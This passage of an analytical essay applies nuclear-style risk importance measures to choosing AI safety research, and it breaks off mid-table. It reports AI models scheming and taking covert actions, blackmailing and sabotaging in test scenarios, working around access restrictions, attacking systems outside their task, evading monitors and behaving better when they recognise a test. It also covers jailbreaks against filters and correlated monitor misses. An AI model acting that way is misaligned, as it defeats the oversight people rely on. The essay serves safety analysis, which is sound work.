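The source of interactions is easy to see in a tree with four events. Borgonovo and Smith looked for interactions in NASA's model of a crewed lunar mission. The model has eight phases, from launch to landing back on Earth, and covers seven main systems, such as propulsion, electric power and life support. The full model contains about 150 fault trees and 800 basic events. After the software discarded cut sets with negligible probability, 4,446 minimal cut sets and 393 basic events remained.

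They changed all the parameters at once, by amounts that analysts considered consistent with the uncertainty in each estimate. Finding the individual, interaction and total effects of all 393 events took 788 runs of the model (2 × 393 + 2) and a few seconds on a personal computer. They treated an interaction as negligible if it made up less than 10% of an event's total effect, which was the case for only 51 events.

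| Event | Share of the change, individual | Share of the change, total |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 0.3% | about 35% |
| 143 | 0.6% | about 33% |
| 374 | 16.8% | 16.8% |

The events have numbers because NASA's details are private. Ranking the events by changing parameters one at a time would have put event 374 first and led managers to concentrate on it. But keeping event 374 at its present probability would have prevented about 17% of the increase in risk, compared with about 35% for event 152.

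Borgonovo and Smith then grouped the 393 events into 15 systems, which let them calculate every interaction with 2¹⁵ = 32,768 runs in about an hour. Interactions among three or more systems were insignificant. The interaction between systems 2 and 3 made the largest contribution, larger than that of any individual system. Protecting either one from deterioration would have eliminated that contribution. The result suggests that pairs may capture most of the interaction in a complicated model if the analyst groups events sensibly, but it comes from only one model.

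They also looked for the size of change at which interactions start to matter. They described the uncertainty in each parameter by an error factor, the ratio of the parameter's 95th percentile to its median, and increased that factor in steps from 1.001 to 12. Individual effects dominated below an error factor of 1.01. Above that, interactions were no longer negligible, and above 1.7 they dominated. Many PRA estimates have error factors far above 1.7.

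Borgonovo and Smith put the threshold at an average change of about 0.004 in an event's probability. That figure is only a rough guide, because they calculate the size of the change as twice the error factor times the median, which does not shrink to zero as the error factor approaches 1, although the spread of the distribution does. The threshold would also differ in another model. Joint importances are larger relative to B when the other events in a cut set are unlikely, so a given absolute change produces more interaction in a very reliable system. In Borgonovo's example of a single cut set with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.3, individual effects make up about 97% of the total change when each probability rises by 0.001. When each rises by 0.5, individual effects make up only about 2%, and the three-way interaction alone accounts for 59%.

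### Increases and reductions

The lunar-mission study modelled increases in failure probabilities, so its results do not carry over directly to research that lowers them. Borgonovo and Smith prove that when every change reverses direction, the individual terms change sign but the terms for pairs do not. If both miss probabilities in the developer's tree rose by half, R would rise by 0.015 + 0.015 + 0.0075 = 0.0375. Halving both would lower R by only 0.0225. When safeguards back one another up, interactions make increases in risk larger and reductions in risk smaller.

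The direction of the change can also affect the ranking. The table below compares the total effects of the four proposed projects with those of a general deterioration, in which each probability rises by the amount its project would have removed. For example, the monitor's miss probability rises from 0.3 to 0.57.

| Event | Total effect if all four improve | Total effect if all four deteriorate |
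|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.0101 | 0.0506 |
| Human review | 0.0011 | 0.0356 |
| Training | 0.0004 | 0.0214 |
| Theft | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

Theft ranks second when the safeguards improve and last when they deteriorate, although each probability changes by the same amount in both cases. The deterioration column applies to a funder whose projects would keep safeguards from getting worse, for instance as AI models learn to evade them. There, review and training are worth far more than security, because each would limit the damage when the others fail. A funder who expects safeguards to improve should use the improvement column, where the monitoring project has already removed most of the risk that review and training could have reduced.

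## Ranking when the size of the change is uncertain

The calculations for the four proposed projects assumed that each would succeed. A real funder has to choose before the results are in, and the project that promises most may also be the likeliest to fail. One way to allow for this is to rank projects by expected risk reduction, the reduction in R averaged over a project's possible outcomes:

expected risk reduction = sum of (probability of each outcome) × (present R − R after that outcome)

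If a project changes the probability x of only one event, the formula simplifies. R is linear in x, so every possible fall in x lowers R by B times that fall, and

expected risk reduction = B × expected fall in x

Only the average reduction in the monitor's miss probability matters here. A project with a one-in-five chance of lowering that probability by 0.27 has the same expected risk reduction, 0.0054, as a project certain to lower it by 0.054.

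Suppose the funder gives the four projects the chances of success below, and that a failed project changes nothing.

| Project | Fall in R if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected fall in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review (V) | 0.015 | 0.6 | 0.009 |
| Training (T) | 0.0075 | 0.9 | 0.00675 |
| Monitoring (M) | 0.027 | 0.2 | 0.0054 |
| Security (W) | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.00475 |

Monitoring drops from first place to third, and review moves into first. Theft was first and review last in the Birnbaum ranking, and they have now switched places. The funder does not need precise chances of success to use this method, since monitoring would regain first place at any chance above one third.

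The short formula requires the fall in x to be independent of the other probabilities in the model. Suppose the developer does not know how well its models conceal harmful behaviour. If they conceal it badly, the reviewers miss 30% of cases and a monitor project would lower m by 0.2. If they conceal it well, the reviewers miss 70% and the project would not lower m at all. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the reviewers' average miss probability is still 0.5 and the average fall in m is 0.1, so the formula gives 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01. The true figure is 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.006, because the project works only when the reviewers would have caught most of the cases anyway.

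When the funder supports two projects, the average reduction in R also depends on how their chances of success are related. If monitoring and review succeed or fail independently, together they lower R by 0.0128 on average, less than the 0.0144 sum of their separate values. If the monitoring project could succeed only when the review project did too, the average reduction would be 0.0117. The best pair is review and security, at 0.01375, although security ranks last on its own. Review and training are almost as good.

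### When the average change is not enough

The short formula also fails for a parameter behind several events. Take again the two monitors that share a detection method, where R = 0.2q² without theft and q is now 0.4. One project would certainly bring q down to 0.3. Another would leave it at 0.1 or 0.5, with equal odds. The average value of q is 0.3 in both cases, but the expected risks differ:

certain project: 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018

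uncertain project: ½ × (0.2 × 0.1²) + ½ × (0.2 × 0.5²) = 0.026

The certain project removes 0.014 of the present risk of 0.032, while the uncertain one removes only 0.006. This is because the curve of R against q is convex, so it gets steeper as q rises. Ending at 0.5 instead of 0.3 adds 0.032 to the risk, while ending at 0.1 instead of 0.3 removes only 0.016. The average of q² equals the square of the average q plus the variance, which is 0.09 + 0.04 here. The funder therefore has to average the risk over the possible outcomes, not calculate it from the average outcome.

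However, the developer may be able to test the new detection method and keep the old one if the new one is worse. In that case, q ends at 0.1 or 0.4, and expected risk is 0.017, slightly lower than with the certain project. An uncertain project is more attractive when the developer can find out which result it got.

### Uncertainty that safeguards share

Convexity also affects the estimate of present risk when there is epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about a parameter's true value rather than chance in the event itself. Suppose the developer thinks the present value of q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. The average is 0.4, but the expected risk is 0.2 × (0.04 + 0.36)/2 = 0.04, which is 25% more than the 0.032 calculated from the average.

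If the two monitors used unrelated methods, each with this same uncertainty, the expected risk would be 0.032. One being worse than the developer believes would not make the other more likely to be worse. With a shared method, if one is worse than believed, the other is too. EPRI calls this state-of-knowledge correlation and covers it in its guidance on PRA uncertainty. The correlation increases the value of research on the shared method. A project that halved q, whatever its present value, would reduce the risk by 0.03 on average, compared with the 0.024 calculated from q = 0.4.

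Borgonovo and Smith prove in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth* (2012) that an analyst can safely use single values for event probabilities under three conditions. Each event's probability must depend on its own parameter, the uncertainties about these parameters must be independent, and the value in the model must be the event's average probability.

The third condition is easy to break by averaging a failure rate instead of a failure probability. In their example of three redundant components, using average failure rates gives a system failure probability of 0.036, but the true average is 0.012. This overestimates the risk, the opposite of the error in the monitor example. It happens because a component's failure probability levels off as its failure rate rises, so very high rates add less risk than very low rates remove.

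### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

F-V and RAW are ratios, so when parameters are uncertain, an analyst can either calculate the ratio for each possible set of values and average the results, or average the numerator and denominator separately and then divide. The two methods can rank events differently.

Suppose the probability of theft is either 0.001 or 0.069, with equal odds, and the other path still contributes 0.03.

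| | Theft probability 0.001 | Theft probability 0.069 | Average of the two ratios | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-V of theft | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| F-V of training, monitoring and review (each) | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

Theft ranks last by the average of the ratios and first by the ratio of the averages. The second ranking is the right one for a funder who wants to know how much risk removing each event would eliminate on average, which is 0.035 for theft and 0.03 for each of the others. Averaging the ratios gives both cases equal weight, even though the high-theft case has more than three times as many expected incidents as the other.

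Borgonovo and Smith propose calculating RAW as a ratio of averages. For one of the two monitors that share a method, RAW is 1/q if theft is left out. If q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, the average of the ratios is 3.3, while the ratio of the averages is 0.08/0.04 = 2. Using the average q of 0.4 gives 2.5.

The result also depends on why the monitor is assumed to fail. If the developer switches it off, they learn nothing about the other monitor, so the ratio is 2. But if they discover that the failed monitor missed something, that is evidence that the method is poor. The odds that q is 0.6 rise to three to one, the expected risk with one monitor failed rises to 0.1, and the ratio becomes 2.5. Borgonovo and Smith include this updating in their definition but note that analysts don't usually do it.

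### How stable the rankings are in real models

An analyst can check a ranking by drawing many sets of parameter values at random and recalculating the importance measures for each. Borgonovo did this in *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization* for the model of a large coolant leak at the Advanced Test Reactor. He gave each of the model's 44 basic events an error factor of 10, drew 4,096 sets of values, and counted how often each event outranked each of the others.

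In the RAW ranking, the events tied for first place stayed there in every draw and those at the bottom never rose, although some in the middle had about a 30% chance of changing places. The F-V ranking was much less stable, and no event was certain to keep its place. The top event had a 28% to 46% chance of ranking below each of six others. The RAW ranking was more stable partly because events under the same OR gate have the same RAW whatever their probabilities, so they stay tied in every draw.

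Borgonovo also sorted the events into categories, with thresholds of 0.05 for F-V and 10 for RAW. Across the draws, eight events fell most often into a less significant category than their single-value scores indicated. One had a single-value F-V of 0.062 but was below 0.05 in 73% of the draws. This is unsurprising because he used skewed distributions. In a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, about 76% of values lie below the mean.

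How often one option beats another is therefore a poor guide to which is better on average. In the developer's case, there is a 76% chance that the security project succeeds and the monitoring project fails, so security would usually reduce risk more. Monitoring still has the higher expected reduction, because it reduces risk by much more than security does when it works.

Borgonovo and Smith tested their version of RAW on NASA's lunar-mission model, this time with all 872 basic events. They compared it with ordinary RAW after allowing for events that share the same uncertainty. Under both versions, 479 events had a RAW of 1, and 51 events that could each cause failure alone tied for first. Of the remaining 342 events, 322 changed rank, by an average of 13 places. One event's RAW rose from 10.6 to 15.9.

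They conclude that the RAW ranking of the most important events is robust. That should reassure a research funder less than it might seem to, because an event that causes failure by itself has the highest possible RAW, whatever its own probability. Theft is such an event in the developer's tree, so it would stay first in the ranking even though the security project has the lowest expected risk reduction.

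Random draws also cover only the uncertainty that the analyst has put into the model. The NRC distinguishes parameter uncertainty from model uncertainty, about how to build the model, and completeness uncertainty, about what the model leaves out. Zhu (2004), in *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, studied a proposal to let a plant's cooling-water pumps stay out of service for 100 hours instead of 25. Two common-cause pump failures had fairly low F-V and RAW scores, but a model without them greatly underestimated how much the proposal would raise the core damage frequency.

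### Decisions made against a limit

Some decisions depend only on whether risk is below a limit. Suppose a regulator lets the developer operate only if R is at most 0.03. If the monitoring project succeeds, R would fall to 0.013, and if the review project succeeds, it would fall to 0.025. Training would lower R only to 0.0325 and security only to 0.035, so neither can meet the limit alone. If the funder can support one project, review is the best choice, with a 60% chance of meeting the limit.

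With two projects, training and security are the best pair for meeting the limit, although neither can meet it alone. If both succeed, R would fall to 0.0275, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. Monitoring and review together have a 68% chance of meeting the limit, since either is enough. However, the combined expected reduction from training and security is 0.0115, which is lower than the 0.01375 from review and security.

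Borgonovo and Cillo (2017) point out in *Deciding with thresholds* that the standard importance measures do not show whether an event could change such a decision. They propose a measure based on the value of information, which is the expected benefit of learning something before deciding. The measure combines the present risk, the limit, and the event's RAW and RRW. An analyst who already has RAW and RRW doesn't need to run the risk model again, because those two scores give the risk with the event certain and with the event impossible.

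*Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) illustrates such a measure with a simple model in which an owner can either leave a system alone or pay for an upgrade that removes practically all the risk. Upgrading is worthwhile if the failure probability exceeds the cost of the upgrade divided by the cost of failure. In one example, failure costs 100 times as much as the upgrade, so the threshold is 0.01. The current failure probability is 0.0074, so the owner does nothing. Learning the system's true strength has value only if it raises the failure probability above 0.01. The value is then the expected cost of failure minus the cost of the upgrade.

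The same reasoning can be applied to the developer's four events. Suppose the developer can scrap this year's model, which removes all the risk, and considers this as bad as 0.03 incidents. R is 0.04, so without further information it should scrap the model. Learning that a particular event would not occur might justify keeping it. The expected value of finding out whether the event will occur, measured in incidents, is

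value = (1 − x) × (0.03 − R/RRW), or zero if this is negative

If scrapping the model were as bad as 0.05 incidents, the developer would keep it by default, and only bad news could change the decision. The value would then be

value = x × (R × RAW − 0.05), or zero if this is negative

| Event | Value with a limit of 0.03 | Value with a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| T (training leaves harmful behaviour) | 0.016 | 0.022 |
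| M (monitor misses it) | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| V (human review misses it) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| W (theft and misuse) | 0 | 0.0098 |

RRW therefore matters for a system that fails its limit, and RAW for one that passes. Theft has by far the highest RAW but no value under the stricter limit, because even certainty that no theft would occur only lowers R to 0.03. *On the relationship between safety and decision significance* (Borgonovo and Cillo, 2018) studies this kind of difference between events that matter for safety and events that could change a decision from accept to reject.

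Most of these values can't be obtained in practice, because nobody can find out in advance whether a thief will succeed. But whether the model has harmful behaviour is settled once training has finished, so an audit could in principle reveal it. The values for T are what a perfect audit would be worth.

### Research that measures a safeguard

Much safeguard research measures how well a safeguard works without improving it. Measuring the monitor's miss probability leaves R where it was, so its expected risk reduction is zero unless somebody acts on the result. Its worth is the value of information:

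value of information = expected result of choosing after learning − expected result of choosing now

Suppose m is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The developer can make only one upgrade: a replacement monitor that misses 15% of cases, or a security improvement that lowers R by 0.005. Replacing the monitor would lower R by 0.035 if m is 0.5 and raise it by 0.005 if m is 0.1, an average reduction of 0.015. Without measuring m, the developer should therefore replace the monitor. After measuring m, the developer would replace the monitor if m is 0.5 and improve security if m is 0.1, for an average reduction of 0.020. The measurement therefore lowers R by an additional 0.005 incidents a year on average, as much as research certain to lower m by 0.05.

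The value of measuring depends on the available choices as well as on the uncertainty. If the developer knew that m was either 0.25 or 0.35, the replacement would be the better upgrade in both cases, so measuring would be worth nothing.

A test that correctly identifies a good or bad monitor 80% of the time is worth 0.001, compared with 0.005 for a perfect test. At 75% accuracy or below, the test is worth nothing, because the developer should replace the monitor even after a favourable result. Even a perfect test has a 50% chance of making no difference, since half the time it confirms the existing plan. *Beyond expected values* (2023) proposes reporting this risk alongside the average, as the probability that a measurement's value is at or below a minimum the decision-maker has chosen.

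The most valuable thing to measure may be an option that nobody currently plans to use. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three protection systems and costs in millions of euros.

| System | Price | Expected damage | Total | Value of learning the system's strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 5.31 | 18.31 | 0.459 |
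| 2 | 15 | 0.84 | 15.84 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.12 | 17.12 | 0 |

System 2 is the best choice given what the buyer knows now, but learning the strength of system 1 is worth over five times as much as learning the strength of system 2. If system 1 proved stronger than expected, the buyer could save up to 2 million euros on the price. Learning the strength of system 3 could never make it the best choice, because its price alone is more than the expected total cost of system 2.

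The example also shows that information can change a decision more often and still be worth less. Learning the typical load on the system would change the choice slightly more often than learning the strength of system 1 (37% of the time against 36%), but would be worth only 0.336 million. Knowing the actual maximum load in advance would be worth 1.88 million, but that load is a matter of chance, so no study could reveal it. Straub and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each value with what the buyer would gain from resolving all epistemic uncertainty, which is 0.92 million here.

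A factor in the nine AI cyber risk models can likewise strongly affect the spread of the estimated loss, and so have a high Borgonovo's delta, without affecting which defence is best. For example, to estimate the value of research on the number of attackers, the modellers would first have to specify what a defender would do differently if the number were higher or lower.

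## Do research results change safeguards by small or large amounts?

The changes in the developer's example so far are invented. Since 2025, AI companies have published some real ones, which they measured by testing a model, adding or improving a safeguard, and testing again. Most of the published improvements are large. The best remove about 95% of failures, but some projects achieved almost nothing.

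### Failure rates before and after

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that read users' requests and the model's answers and block harmful content, such as help with chemical weapons. The company generated 10,000 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and tried them on its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them.

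*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written rule against covert actions before doing anything. A covert action meant deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. Across 26 evaluations, with more than 180 test environments that differed from those used in training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI also tested the effect of the training on conversations representative of real use, where deception fell by a smaller proportion, from 31.4% to 14.2%.

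Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report one small change and several larger ones in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. On average it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to 3%, and with about three times as much of this data it fell to 1%. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's intended character cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

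The weakest result concerns a "confirmation policy", a set of instructions that tell an AI agent when to stop and ask for the user's approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of this policy in simulated office work, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. The policy cut harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for the model GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

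The last three columns below follow from the published rates.

| Safeguard and test | Before | After | Fall (percentage points) | Proportional cut | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, generated jailbreaks | 86% | 4.4% | 81.6 | 95% | 20 |
| Training against covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 12.6 | 97% | 33 |
| Training against covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 8.4 | 97% | 29 |
| Same training, deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 17.2 | 55% | 2.2 |
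| Examples of declining temptation | 22% | 15% | 7 | 32% | 1.5 |
| Examples with reasons | 22% | 3% | 19 | 86% | 7.3 |
| Examples with reasons, more data | 22% | 1% | 21 | 95% | 22 |
| Stories and documents, blackmail | 65% | 19% | 46 | 71% | 3.4 |
| Confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 10.8 | 57% | 2.4 |
| Confirmation policy, GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.4 | 12% | 1.1 |

Improvements become harder to measure as failures become rare. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack successive versions of Anthropic's filters and counted the serious vulnerabilities found. The attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the earlier version (0.019 per thousand) and one in 198,000 attempts on the final version (0.005 per thousand). The rate fell by 73%, but that figure depends on a single discovery. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce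 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

Companies have more reason to publish projects that worked than ones that failed, so the table probably makes research look more effective than it usually is. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide a fairer sample in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, because they collected researchers' ideas before anyone had tested them. They mainly studied AI agents that design and test training methods. The agents worked on ten kinds of failure in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten.

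Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the model's original score and a perfect one, which equals the proportional cut in the failure rate. For example, training that cut a model's failure rate from 40% to 10% would have closed 75% of the gap. Each kind of failure had three to five tests, which they combined with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left even one test unimproved. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

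Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the abilities check. The comparison is unfair to the humans because they had one attempt each, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 methods and so partly reflects luck. But a funder who pays for one idea at a time is in a similar position to the humans. The agents did not always achieve large cuts either. Their scores ranged from 17% to 29% in a set of sycophancy runs that tested how much each part of their setup mattered.

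### Equal amounts, equal proportions or complete removal

A Birnbaum ranking assumes that research cuts every failure rate by the same number of percentage points, while a ranking by F-V assumes that it cuts every rate by the same proportion. The results in the table are much closer to equal proportions, though they fit neither assumption. The largest fall in percentage points is about 200 times the smallest, while the largest proportional cut is about eight times the smallest. Much of this difference arises because low failure rates have little room to fall. A rate of 3.4%, for example, cannot fall by 20 points.

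The confirmation policy allows a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI tried the same safeguard on four models.

| Model | Without policy | With policy | Fall (percentage points) | Proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 7.8 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 10.8 | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 12.5 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.4 | 12% |

The cuts for the three GPT-5.6 models are nearly equal in proportion but differ in absolute size. Astra doesn't fit either pattern. OpenAI trained it to be careful with consequential actions, so it may already have avoided most of the mistakes the policy prevents.

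Changes this large are a serious problem for ranking by Birnbaum importance alone. Birnbaum importance puts theft first in the developer's tree, but a monitor project that cut the miss probability by more than a third would lower R more than eliminating theft would. Eight of the ten results in the first table are changes of more than a third. None of these studies measured protection against theft, so there is no similar figure for it.

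Scoring by complete removal looks more accurate given this evidence than it did in theory. If a project removes 95% of a safeguard's failures, F-V overstates its value by about a twentieth. For the monitor, such a project would lower R by 0.0285, compared with 0.03 for a perfect monitor. Three safeguards in the table reached 95% or more in at least one test, so a funder who expected similar results could rank projects by F-V with little error.

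The error is much larger for projects that succeed only partly. Cutting the monitor's miss probability by 12% lowers R by about 0.0035, roughly an eighth of the reduction from eliminating misses completely. Halving the probability of theft lowers R by more, 0.005, even though theft has a much lower F-V. An eightfold spread in proportional cuts can reverse any F-V ranking in which the scores differ by less than a factor of eight. Projects on the same safeguard have the same F-V, but their results can differ just as widely. Kutasov and colleagues cut one failure rate by 32% with one set of examples and by 95% with another.

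Nine of the ten results also cut the parameter by more than 18%. For a parameter that two safeguards share, the derivative's estimate of the effect of a cut that large is off by more than a tenth.

### From a test result to a model parameter

The developer's m is the probability that the monitor misses harmful behaviour in a year when training has left some in the model. Published tests don't measure this probability. They usually make failure more likely on purpose, because it is hard to compare models on a test they almost never fail. OpenAI says that the failure rates on several of its tests are not estimates of how often the failures occur in normal use. An analyst therefore can't put the "before" and "after" rates directly into a fault tree.

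The developer could avoid this problem by applying the proportional cut to a separate estimate of the present probability. That works only if the cut is the same in use as in the test, and the little evidence available is discouraging. The training against covert actions cut them by 97% in the specially built environments and by 55% in the realistic chats. If the developer applied these figures to t, the first would lower R by 0.029 and the second by 0.016. OpenAI warns that the tests used different methods and are not directly comparable, and it does not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller.

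The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows a similar pattern. It reflects many training changes, so it does not measure the effect of any single project, but OpenAI ran both models through the same tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks computer systems outside its task when the task is nearly impossible | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Works around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% | 70% |
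| Serious misbehaviour in simulated reruns of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |

The reruns are the closest of the three to ordinary work, and they show the smallest improvement. Less serious misbehaviour fell by only 30%, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. Two examples are a reason to discount a laboratory result before using it in a risk model, though they are too few to show that realistic tests always give smaller reductions.

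OpenAI cautions that the zero in the table does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real settings. The same system card reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which built a different simulation of difficult security challenges. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500, a 97% reduction. An analyst who had set the probability to zero after OpenAI's test would have missed a failure that occurred in 12% of runs in a related test.

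Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, its measured failure rate is 8%. If training raised that share to three fifths and changed nothing else, the measured rate would fall to 4%, but the model's behaviour in use would stay the same.

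OpenAI found signs of this effect in its work with Apollo. After the training against covert actions, the models showed more awareness of being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and rarer when they added them. In Apollo's later tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Given this and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. However, awareness does not explain everything, since Astra's advantage in the coding reruns was slightly larger, at 57% instead of 53%, when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned a test.

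The size of the change also depends on what is counted. Anthropic's 4.4% is a rate per prompt, but an attacker can try many prompts. If 20 attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 59% with the filters and nearly 100% without them, so the 95% cut per prompt would be a 41% cut per attacker. Real attempts are not independent, and one successful answer is much less useful to an attacker than a method that works on every question. In a public challenge with eight questions, four of 339 participants got detailed answers to all of them, and Anthropic judged that only one had found a universal method. The filters' failure rate could be 4.4%, 1.2% or 0.3%, depending on whether the risk model counts prompts, people who get all the answers, or people who find a universal method.

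A cut measured on one model may not apply to the next one, as the confirmation policy shows. But Chen and colleagues repeated the best automated methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals and still found improvements on a test that the agents had never seen. They also found that a method tuned on only one test did not generalise. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on situations like those in their test lowered the test's failure rate but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit. Progress on known failures does not rule out new ones, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other kinds in later models.

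### Safeguards that change together or fail together

A single intervention often changes several failure rates. The confirmation policy did so in OpenAI's office tests, although by very different proportions.

| Type of failure | GPT-5.6 Sol, without → with policy | Cut | GPT-6 Astra, without → with policy | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% → 7.4% | 81% | 6.8% → 4.3% | 37% |
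| Weakening security | 8.1% → 1.9% | 77% | 0% → 0% | none possible |
| Leaking data | 14.1% → 8.8% | 38% | 4.3% → 4.5% | slight rise |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% → 8.4% | 35% | 1.7% → 1.4% | 18% |

Representing the policy as one parameter, with every failure rate proportional to it, would get these effects wrong. Estimating each type of failure separately would be better. Some of the smaller differences, such as the rise in data leaks for Astra, may be due to chance.

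Other training also has wide effects, not all of them good. Chen and colleagues note that reducing one kind of failure can make another worse. So when they had the agents work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they required the agents to address all ten failures together and rejected any method that significantly worsened one. In about 60 hours, the agents brought the model close to the released version's alignment scores.

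These examples show that projects can change several parameters, but not that the changes interact. Leaking data and making an unauthorised payment are alternative ways to cause harm, so the benefits of reducing each one add together. The changes would interact only if a project changed two safeguards on the same path, such as training and monitoring.

With GPT-6 Astra, for example, the two safeguards moved in opposite directions. OpenAI found that it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor, because its written reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour. When instructed to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In the developer's tree, a new model that halved t would lower R by 0.015 if nothing else changed. If the monitor's miss probability also rose from 0.3 to 0.45, R would fall by only 0.0075, and if it doubled to 0.6, R would not change. OpenAI found fewer violations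 overall, and much of its evidence about evasion comes from tests that told the model to evade. Still, a funder who credited the training improvement without checking the monitor could overestimate the benefit by a factor of two or more.

There is also direct evidence that similar monitors make similar mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of filter on recorded attacks. One is a separate language model that reads the conversation, and the other, a probe, is a simple calculation on the internal activity of the protected model. The scores of two separate language models correlated more strongly with each other than the probe's scores did with those of the better language model. Combining the two language models improved detection only modestly, while combining the probe with one of them improved it substantially, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data.

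This supports the earlier suspicion that a second copy of a monitor would miss many of the same cases, and gives some reason to prefer research on a different kind of monitor. A fault tree also needs the probability that both monitors miss the same attack. If each misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss 1%. If half of each monitor's misses are shared, both miss 5%, so the path is five times as risky as it would be with independent misses. A correlation between scores shows whether assuming independence understates or overstates the risk, but not by how much.

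Measurements can also share errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the uncertainties in AI agents' research results are correlated, because the agents share training data and internal weights, the studies share assumptions and methods, and the humans who check them share biases. If the people combining the results misjudge these correlations, their overall assessment can be wrong even when each piece of evidence is correct.

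The same could happen to the developer's estimates. Suppose t, m and v all come from tests that the models recognise as tests, and that the models behave better and hide their misbehaviour less carefully in them. If each true value is 1.5 times the measured one, the path through training, monitoring and review produces about 0.10 incidents a year instead of 0.03.

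## Can the size of the change be estimated before the research is done?

The finite-change rankings so far have used numbers that a real funder would not have, such as the monitor's miss probability after a project that nobody has started. Research is hard to predict, and the people who know most about a project are often the ones applying for the money. B can be calculated without forecasting what a project will achieve, so a funder could reasonably prefer this derivative to a finite-change calculation that depends on a guess.

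A bad forecast can make a ranking worse. Suppose the monitor project would actually lower m by 0.04 and the security project would lower w by 0.005. The security project is then the better choice, because it lowers R by 0.005 and the monitor project lowers it by only 0.004. B correctly ranks theft first. But if the monitor team had predicted a fall of 0.2 in m, the finite-change ranking would have put monitoring first, with an apparent reduction of 0.02 in R.

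However, B would have given the wrong order if the monitor project had lowered m by more than 0.05. Ranking by B assumes that each project changes its parameter by the same amount, and ranking by F-V assumes that each cuts it by the same proportion. These assumptions are forecasts too, although nobody made them by looking at the projects. The practical question is whether a separate forecast for each project is more accurate than one of these defaults.

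### How much weight a forecast deserves

A funder does not have to choose between trusting a forecast completely and ignoring it. A standard statistical correction moves each forecast part of the way towards a default:

estimated cut = default cut + k × (forecast cut − default cut)

Here k is between 0 and 1. If forecasts are right on average and their errors are unrelated to the true results, the best k is the variance of the true cuts divided by the variance of the forecasts, which is the share of the variation in forecasts that reflects real differences between projects. Setting k to 0 gives every project the same proportional cut and so produces the F-V ranking, while setting it to 1 means taking each forecast at face value.

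Suppose the default is a 50% cut, a training team forecasts 20%, and a security team forecasts 90%.

| k | Training: fall in R | Security: fall in R |
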